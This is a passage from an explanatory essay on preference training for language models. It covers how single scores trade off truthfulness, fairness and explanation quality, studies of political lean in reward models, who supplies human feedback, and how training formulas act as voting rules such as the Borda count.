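If a model chooses a candidate because of her gender and its explanation says so, the explanation is faithful but the decision is unfair. Ordinary preference training still has to give the whole answer a single score.

### One score for three qualities

Suppose two outputs earn the following scores between 0 and 1. The last two columns combine them in different ways.

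| | Truthfulness | Fairness | Explanation | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Output 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Output 2 wins with equal weights, and output 1 wins when truthfulness counts for 60%. If fairness and explanation share the remaining weight equally, the ranking flips when the weight on truthfulness passes about 45%. With equal weights, one extra point of fairness makes up for one lost point of truthfulness, but when truthfulness counts for 60%, it takes three extra points.

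Preference labels also contain an implicit exchange rate. A rater who picks output 2 accepts a loss of 0.3 in truthfulness for gains of 0.3 in fairness and 0.2 in explanation. Training can then amplify a slight preference for that output. If 60% of raters pick output 2, the ideal policy with β at 0.1 produces it about 98% of the time.

The trade-off between these goals also depends on what raters can check. If they can't check the facts, truthfulness carries no weight in practice, even if the guidelines rank it first. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) varied the style of answers independently of the values they expressed, and found that reward models consistently favoured style over values, a priority that developers probably didn't choose.

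Even explicit weights can mislead about how much each criterion affects the ranking. Suppose all candidate answers score between 0.85 and 0.90 for truthfulness but between 0.2 and 0.9 for fairness. With weights of 0.6 for truthfulness and 0.2 for fairness, truthfulness can change the total by at most 0.03 and fairness by up to 0.14, so the ranking depends mostly on fairness despite its smaller weight.

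Some real conflicts have already come up. Reward models that avoided stereotypes more tended to be less sensitive to context, and on BiasQA a penalty for stereotyping also discouraged rationales that disclosed the stereotyping.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

A single score can also mask a conflict between these goals. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, then tested them for political bias. They used Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

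For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. One pair consists of a claim that investment in clean energy will create jobs and an objection that subsidies for it distort the market. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with size. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left. The larger ones leaned further, but the models also differed in their training data.

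Fulay and colleagues checked the truthfulness datasets for political content by searching for political keywords and reading the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset was political, and little of it took a side. One of the few exceptions was a question about the main cause of recent global warming, with "human actions" as the answer. They removed all of this political content before training the models described above. A separate search with GPT-3.5 also found very little.

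Style could also be responsible. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a reward model might learn to penalise the word. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. On the generated facts it showed a similar lean, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to that of the Pythia models.

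### Where the lean might come from

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) cites this result to support his view that training models to be honest must make them lean left. He argues that denial of climate change and vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right, so a model that follows the evidence will look left-wing. The article presents no new data.

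The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general political effect and a separate adjustment for each topic. The table shows the sum of the two for the models trained on truthfulness data. A negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
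| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

If scientific consensus caused the lean, the lean should be near its strongest on climate change. Instead, it is strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and it reverses on the death penalty. Evidence also couldn't prove many of the test statements, such as the claim that police reform is necessary. Hagendorff's argument works better for specific factual claims than for this test.

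Alternatively, the reward models may have inherited the lean from the language models they were built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. Reducing this difference substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, far more than TruthfulQA could supply. However, Christian and colleagues did not test for a left-right lean.

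Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, estimate that Pythia's training text contains 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. For most of the models they studied, political stances closely matched those in the training data. For Pythia, the correlation was not statistically significant, which they attribute to its many invalid answers. The training text is therefore a plausible cause of this result, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

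Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's views on unrelated ones. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved its views on criminal justice and the environment to the right, and left-leaning answers moved them to the left. Training on plain statements of scientific fact might similarly push a model towards the politics of the people who tend to write them. This is speculation, because Graham and colleagues did not test reward models or truthfulness data.

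A useful experiment would be to train the same Pythia models with the labels reversed, so that falsehoods earn high scores. If those models leaned right, the original ones had probably learned to associate truth with the left. If they still leaned left, something else would have to be causing the left lean.

No direct replication of the original experiment seems to exist. Evidence on the effect of size is mixed and comes from language models rather than reward models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models preferred left-leaning parties more strongly on a German voting quiz. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that instruction tuning moved models to the left but that size made little difference among the tuned open models.

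### Better fact-checking without a new bias

Improving truthfulness does not have to make a model less fair. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models to judge claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each attributed to an invented user. They varied the user's job to see whether a model doubted the same claim more when it came from, for example, a line cook instead of an accountant.

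In tests of six model families, post-training made models from every family better at telling true claims from false ones. Only two families became reliably more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs, and both had used versions of the open Tülu 3 recipe. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B make the best comparison because they share a base model. Both improved at fact-checking, but only Tülu 3 developed the bias. The effect was under one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models doubted lower-status users more.

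So the bias came with one training recipe, and accuracy did not require it. In OLMo 2, the other affected model, the bias appeared during supervised training, before any preference data was used, so reweighting the rewards later would not have prevented it.

### Explanations for different people

Fairness can also conflict with explanation quality when a model justifies decisions about different people. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models explain decisions in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal cases. The prompt stated the decision, and each case had two versions that differed only in details that signalled the person's group, mainly the name. Veldanda compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight automatic measures, including length, tone, hedging and reading level.

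All eight measures showed statistically significant differences. The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. Qwen3 32B was the least consistent, with an average difference of 74 words, compared with about 13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

However, these main tests are weak evidence of unfairness. They use absolute differences, which cannot be negative, so almost any change in wording counts as a disparity. Swapping one White man's name for another's might also change an explanation by 13 words, but the study does not report this baseline.

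The signed differences are more informative, and they don't all disadvantage minorities. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men did. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, but that difference comes from only 40 pairs. The differences by race were small and not significant. Veldanda also acknowledges that no people rated the explanations, that the study covered only English, and that a name can signal class or culture as well as ethnicity. It is therefore still unclear whether anyone received a worse explanation.

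Veldanda then tried instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision equally well. Neither instruction significantly reduced the group differences in length, tone or reading level. But both greatly reduced the group differences in how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision. This could mean that everyone now gets an explanation tied to their own case, or that everyone gets the same generic one. A model rewarded for equal explanations can likewise earn the reward by making the better explanation worse.

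### Keeping the scores apart

The simplest alternative to a single overall label is to train a separate reward model for each quality. Raters judge truthfulness and fairness separately, and the developer combines the reward models' scores and can change how much each one counts without collecting new labels. But the raters' judgements may still not be independent, since a rater's overall impression of a response also affects how accurate it seems.

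A developer can also score parts of an answer. In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained one reward model to find factual errors in individual sentences, another to find irrelevant or repetitive passages, and a third to judge whether the whole answer was complete. If output 1 has a low fairness score because of one careless sentence, training can target that sentence without changing the accurate ones.

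Constraints replace weights with minimum standards. Applied to the three qualities, the objective could be to maximise

E[r_explanation(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[r_truth(x, y)] ≥ t and E[r_fair(x, y)] ≥ f

where t and f are the lowest acceptable average scores. With t at 0.7 and f at 0.4, only output 1 qualifies. If the developer lowers t to 0.5, both qualify, and output 2 wins because it has the better explanation.

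To train with such a constraint, the developer adds a term such as λ · (E[r_truth(x, y)] − t) to the objective, where t is the minimum truthfulness. The algorithm raises λ while truthfulness is below t and lowers it, though never below zero, while truthfulness is above t. λ is still an exchange rate between truthfulness and the other goals, but training finds the value that meets the minimum.

Constraints can also select compromises that maximizing a weighted sum would not. Suppose three answers score (1.0, 0.3), (0.3, 1.0) and (0.6, 0.6) for truthfulness and fairness. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two answers scores at least 0.65, so the balanced answer never wins. If each answer must score at least 0.5 on both qualities, only the balanced one passes. However, the formula above constrains averages. A policy that alternated between the first two answers would average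 0.65 on both qualities and pass, even though each answer would fall below 0.5 on one of them.

Dai and colleagues tested constrained training in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a harm score below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and the model also became more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca, had no preference training, so any reasonable safety training might have produced much of this gain. The researchers also report better results than from combining the two scores using fixed weights. They measured only helpfulness and harm, so the experiment doesn't show how well one model can meet separate standards for truthfulness and fairness.

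Other methods leave the weights adjustable. Ramé and colleagues proposed "rewarded soups" in 2023, in which the developer trains one copy of a model for each reward, then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions a user wants. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead varies the weights on individual rubric criteria, uses the resulting reward to select responses, and fine-tunes a model on them. It applies this method to political values, harmfulness, sycophancy and discrimination. The developer must choose these weights before fine-tuning, so changing them means training again.

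### Which conflicts this resolves

Separate scores can help resolve a conflict when a better answer exists. If the model could write an output that scored 0.9 for truthfulness, 0.8 for fairness and 0.7 for explanation, nobody would need to choose between the original two outputs. Separate scores show which qualities each output needs to improve, and developers can then train the model to combine all three.

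Sometimes no answer meets all three goals. A short explanation may have to leave out a qualification that makes it accurate, and a longer one may lose the reader. Constrained training shows the developer the size of this trade-off. If λ for truthfulness settles at 3, the last point of truthfulness lowered explanation quality by about three points. Someone still has to decide whether that trade is worthwhile. With adjustable weights, the user may decide, even a user who would happily give up accuracy for answers that agree with them.

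None of these methods can protect a quality that its score doesn't measure. A separate reward model for explanations does not help with faithfulness if it is given only the text. Separating truthfulness from fairness would not remove the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found, because the lean was in the truthfulness score itself. A developer could limit the average score gap between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Like a penalty on score gaps between social groups, however, this would also shrink justified differences, such as one between statements about the causes of global warming.

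## Who supplies the feedback

Raters share their influence over a model with the groups of people who hire them, write the guidelines, and choose the weights and minimum standards. Increasingly, they also share it with other models.

### The people behind a label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about Catholics. The table lists who affects the kind of joke it learns to tell.

| Who | What they can change | In the case of the joke |
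|---|---|---|
| Authors of principles and guidelines | What counts as better, and which quality wins in a conflict | Whether gentle mockery of a religion counts as harm |
| Managers who select and check raters | Who gives the judgements, and which ones reach training | Whether to hire people who find such jokes harmless |
| People who write the prompts | Which subjects the labels cover | Whether any rater ever sees a joke about religion |
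| Paid raters | Which of the available answers wins | Whether the pun beats the crueller joke |
| Users who click a rating | Which released answers earn extra reward | Whether the crueller joke gets more thumbs-up |
| Models that give AI feedback | How a written principle applies to each answer | Whether this particular pun is "respectful" |

The people who write the guidelines have the widest influence, because one sentence can affect every comparison. Raters have some freedom in how they interpret that sentence, but they usually choose only among the answers on the screen. If both answers are cruel jokes, for example, they can only pick the less cruel one. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documents, found two projects, Anthropic's in 2022 and Meta's Llama 3, that let raters edit an answer as well as choose one. The people who process the labels also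 have some influence. Anthropic's 2022 project discarded comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference.

Prompt writers also influence the feedback, because they choose the questions. OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and raters ranked the answers. According to Ouyang and colleagues, only 1.1% of those prompts asked for a moral judgement, so the raters had few chances to express a view on moral questions directly.

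Users' ratings can change a model after its release, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed, but the company decides whether the ratings count and how much. A model that gives AI feedback cannot rewrite the principles it applies, but it may apply them to far more answers than any human rater could read, and what it classes as "respectful" comes from its own training.

### InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on four criteria. They measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers. They also scored the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt comfortable judging. The last question partly substituted for hiring by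 demographic group, which the company could not legally do.

The rough cutoffs for hiring were 75% agreement with OpenAI's researchers on both sensitive texts and rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers' judgement therefore shaped the data through both the guidelines and the choice of people to apply them. An applicant who understood the task perfectly but often disagreed with the researchers about what was offensive would probably not have got the job.

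Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which amounts to about four, four and three people. Three-quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and about 90% had a degree. More than half described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. (Chalkidis treats this as a figure for where the raters lived, which the survey did not ask.)

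The raters who were screened for agreement with the researchers did not agree with each other unusually often. Their agreement rate was 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that had skipped the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues report that the second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which is some evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of its own raters. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the results provide little evidence about people who would never sign up for this work.

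Other early rater pools differed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, surveyed 21 of its raters and found them more likely to be White and American. Anthropic's 2022 raters all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. Anthropic picked the most prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and did not filter them by agreement.

In a pool of 40 raters, a few people can change which answer the trained model usually gives. Suppose 32 raters come from a group that prefers answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and eight come from a group that prefers A 20% of the time. If everyone rates equally often, A wins 52% of comparisons. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out giving the two answers equally often, ideal training makes it give A 69% of the time. If four more raters from the smaller group replace four from the larger one, A wins 48% of comparisons,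 and the ideally trained model gives it only 31% of the time.

### What developers disclose now

Outsiders can do this sort of analysis for InstructGPT because OpenAI published so much about it. Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), covering releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025. The questions included who chose the objectives, how the company hired and prepared its raters, and what it did with their labels. He graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account).

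Detailed accounts of who supplied the feedback exist only for GPT, Claude and Llama, and they date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and later models give no further information on how it recruits raters. Anthropic says in more recent documents that it works with "data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers. Meta described a multi-step test for the people who wrote Llama 2's example answers, but did not report how many annotators there were or their demographics. For half of the model families, Chalkidis found nothing stating who had chosen the objectives. He concludes that the development teams most likely chose them on behalf of their employers.

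Secrecy is one possible reason for the decline. Chalkidis suggests others, including a shift of attention to reasoning and the possibility that companies had little new to report about human feedback. Companies also use less human feedback. Meta wrote that models generated most of the data for the later stages of Llama 3's training. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource feedback work around the world, mostly to poorer countries, but the developers' documents do not acknowledge this.

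The little that developers disclosed in 2026 is consistent with this. For example, Anthropic said in its October reports that training data may include user feedback, but this does not show who the raters were.

As models take over more of the labelling, influence moves from raters to the people who write the principles. Someone who rewrites a principle can change the verdict in every comparison where it applies, whereas a rater in a pool of 40 supplies perhaps a fortieth of the labels. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". By Claude 2, a year later, the company was advertising a constitution with explicit values, in contrast to values that emerge implicitly from human feedback.

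This concentrates power but makes some of it easier to inspect. Anyone can read Claude's constitution, see who wrote it and object to a sentence, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can object to a particular InstructGPT label. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that developers can also draw principles from public deliberation, so the authors need not be employees.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

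Who supplies the feedback would matter less if people mostly wanted the same thing. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The sample includes groups matched to the census in the UK and the US, but all participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and White, Western and educated people were overrepresented.

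Each participant first completed a survey and then had up to six conversations with models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what made an answer good because they wanted participants to apply their own standards.

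The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

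Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who asks a group of people to rate the models and releases the group's favourite. They measured how highly everybody else had rated that model. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population liked less. Collecting more labels from the same few people would not fix this.

Asking only men tended to produce a worse choice for the US sample as a whole. Somewhat surprisingly, asking 100 White Americans tended to produce a better choice for the whole sample than asking 100 representative Americans did, but a worse one for non-White participants, which a population average would have hidden.

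No model came close to pleasing everybody. In the US sample, the most popular one won 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

### What people ask for in their own words

Ratings show which answer people liked, but only among those a model gave. PRISM's survey also asked participants to write two to five sentences as if they were instructing an AI model how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) classified all 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned.

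Truthfulness came up in 49% of the replies, far more than any other value, and most values appeared in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the model to state unpopular views. An answer that cites a study but sticks to the consensus could satisfy the first group and annoy the third. Participants openly disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety restrictions should be.

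Many replies also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone might want a balanced answer about nuclear power but also want the model to write a one-sided speech when asked. People can't express a rule like this by choosing between two answers to one prompt.

The replies averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and a person who left out fairness may still care about it. When the same survey asked people to rate the importance of factual answers, helpfulness and fluency, the averages were between 86 and 89 out of 100. The classification is also somewhat subjective. Two people who independently coded a sample had an agreement score (Cohen's κ) of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

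Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that models still make things up because current methods fail to identify what people want. This seems doubtful, because developers know that users want accurate answers. But raters can't always tell which answers are accurate, and asking people to describe their values would not solve that problem.

### Whose opinions models match

Other researchers start from a finished model and ask whose views its answers resemble. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with OpinionQA, a set of questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. According to Chalkidis's summary, models with alignment training reflected the views of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, while models trained only to predict text were closer to moderates with low incomes. The comparison suggests that alignment training moved the models' answers towards the views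 of one part of the public, but it does not show whether raters, guidelines or example answers were responsible.

*Reward Model Perspectives* applies the approach to seven open reward models. Each model scores every possible answer to a survey question, and a formula (the softmax) turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "a lot", "some" and "none", the match with a group of people is

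1 − D / (N − 1)

averaged over all questions. N is the number of possible answers, and D is the average number of steps by which one would have to move the model's percentages to reproduce the group's. Suppose there are four answers, the model puts everything on the second, and the group splits evenly between the first and second. Half the total has to move one step, so D is 0.5 and the match is 0.83.

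The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. This looks like the opposite of the 2023 result for trained chatbots. The seven models also ranked the 60 groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. But OpenAssistant developed three of them, so the seven results are not independent evidence.

The softmax may also explain part of the result. Scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 become 37%, 33% and 30%, while scores of 1, 0 and −1 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Both sets of scores rank the answers in the same order, but the first gives nearly even percentages, which will tend to match groups whose members are divided. Groups with more extreme political views did match the reward models relatively badly, as one would expect if many of the models' percentages were fairly even. One could check this by rescaling each model's scores and seeing whether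 the same groups still matched best.

Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. A reward model's opinions could therefore resemble those of Southerners even if none of its raters were Southern, so a match in opinions is not enough to identify the raters.

### Training on one group's ratings

Researchers have to change the raters and keep the rest of the training the same to find out what raters contribute. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people from the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they did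 not all give the same rating.

Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they are presumably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 4.9 points, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised them by 4.6.

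The choice of raters changed the trained models, but the scores do not show that one group gave better feedback. GPT-4o mini scored all the outputs, and if it scores emotional awareness more as White liberals would, models trained on their ratings will score higher. The researchers found 85% agreement between its scores and those of human experts, but this does not show whether conservative or Black participants would have ranked the finished models the same way.

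How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect than which group they chose. The table shows how much toxicity fell, compared with the untrained models, when they prepared the same ratings in each of five ways.

| What they did when raters disagreed | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 points |
| Averaged the ratings | 22.9 points |
| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 points |
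| Took the first rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Kept only unanimous answers | 3.9 points |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. The table is consistent with this, but the results could also reflect how much data each method keeps and how noisy that data is. Requiring unanimity discards about 85% of the answers, which may be enough to explain the last row. Keeping every rating supplies about three times as many ratings as taking one per answer. Averaging yields only one rating per answer, as does taking the first rater's rating, yet it did much better. However, an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, even if the raters share the same values and differ only because they sometimes click carelessly.

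The number of rating options also mattered. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points when raters had five options but by 19.8 when they had two. This difference is slightly larger than the one between women's and men's ratings.

### Values, knowledge, attention and working conditions

Two raters may choose differently because they want different things, or because one knows more, read more carefully or had more time. A rater who marks a tweet in African American English as offensive may be prejudiced or may simply not know the dialect, and the label is the same in both cases.

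These studies are best at ruling out differences in the material as the reason people's feedback differed. Ali and colleagues had all their participants judge answers from the same pool. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so a model could rank low in one country because people there asked about things it handled badly. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation. They also found that preferences still differed when several people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

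Knowledge also matters less for questions of opinion. OpinionQA has no answer key, and a disagreement about abortion is unlikely to be caused by one side missing a fact. The role of knowledge is less clear for toxicity, because a rater has to recognise an insult before objecting to it. Ali and colleagues' regression accounts for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, but not for what people knew.

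Differences in attention are harder to rule out. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. This excludes the least attentive people, but not those who read the first answer closely and skim the fifth. In the PluriHarms data, less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, so a group with more tired or distracted members could look more tolerant than it is.

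People within each group also differ in their values. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Women disagreed with one another about as much as men did. A rater's gender is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular answer, even though women's and men's average ratings differ.

None of the studies varied working conditions, so a difference between their datasets could come from the pay, the time or the people. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Ali and colleagues' participants typically finished the whole study in about ten minutes. OpenAI's contractors worked on a longer project, and nearly 90% of the 19 who answered its survey thought the pay was fair.

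One experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would recruit two groups of raters, show everyone some answers twice to measure attention, and randomly give half of each group more time and a reliable source to read. If the gap between the groups' ratings closed, the developer would need better-informed or less hurried raters. If the gap remained, better working conditions would make the disagreement clearer but would not resolve it.

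## How conflicting judgments are combined

Even well-informed, unhurried raters would disagree about jokes and politics, but a developer training a single model has to combine their judgments into one way of answering. The procedure for combining them is called an aggregation rule. Developers rarely choose one deliberately, but the training formula contains one anyway. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that in machine learning generally, a loss function that combines many people's preferences works as a voting rule, whether or not its designers acknowledge it.

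### The vote inside the training formula

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives A about 98% of the time.

With β at 1, the policy would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. So β also determines how much the minority's judgments count. This is a side effect, since developers set β to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model.

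When raters rank three answers, the one that a majority ranks first can lose under the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. The rule gives an answer 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. Suppose 55% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A would beat either B or C by 55 to 45 in a head-to-head vote. But per hundred raters, B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45, so B wins the Borda count.

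Pooled training also favors B, although most raters prefer A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the ideal policy gives B more than 99% of the time.

This result is arguably reasonable, because every rater ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda count as favouring compromise answers over polarising ones. The usual criticism is that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

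### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the match with the Borda count holds in general. They study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. A reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer, which gives the same order as Borda points.

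The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, so that a single best set of scores always exists.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, slightly changing one answer's score cannot reduce the loss, which is true only if the answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. In the example, A actually wins 55% of the time against B and 55% against C. The fitted scores predict 37% and 73%, which are both wrong but average 55%, so the fit is as good as it can be. Since raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, the answer with the higher average win rate must also have the higher score.

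No real project meets these conditions exactly. Raters compare only a few answers to each prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from those comparisons. The theorem describes the rule that the training formula approximates when nothing else affects the result.

Preparing the labels differently can change the rule. Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which can look like merely removing noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this leads to Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the winner changes to A.

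The Borda count also ignores much of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point worse for 80% of users and twenty points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it then benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but answers that do so lose 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot is trained to leave the grant out.

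A better learning algorithm would not always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method with a deterministic output can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A method can recover the order if people's differences behave like random noise that follows the same pattern for every answer. The differences in the Pell Grant case don't follow the same pattern, because the people who benefit from the mention benefit enormously. Ignoring strong feelings can also be useful, since a rule that gave them full weight would favour whichever group had the most extreme preferences.

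### Arrow's theorem and what it leaves open

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine rankings without such oddities. The rule had to accept any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete ranking without cycles. If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking must place A above B. The collective order of A and B may depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions.

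A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is complete and free of cycles. In the idealised setting above, it also respects unanimous preferences, and no single rater dictates the result. Independence therefore has to fail. In the example, A beats B by 55 to 45 when C is left out, but B wins when C is included, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

This matters more for language models than for elections, because a model generates the candidate answers. Everyone in the example ranks C directly below B, so C could be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Halpern and colleagues note that sampled answers often include many near-copies, and that their number reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. A model that tends to paraphrase one answer could therefore make that answer more likely to win.

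*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and presents it as a fundamental limitation. The theorem applies equally to elections with three or more candidates, which people still use to make collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the more practical lesson that Arrow's independence condition has to be relaxed. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, not those that use comparable measures of how much each person benefits.

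Relaxing independence allows many reasonable rules, but they can disagree completely. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which forms a cycle.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Adds up points for each place | C, B, A |
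| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority that completes a cycle | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the three rules, and all three treat every voter equally. A developer cannot determine which rule to use from the votes alone.

### Two basic requirements

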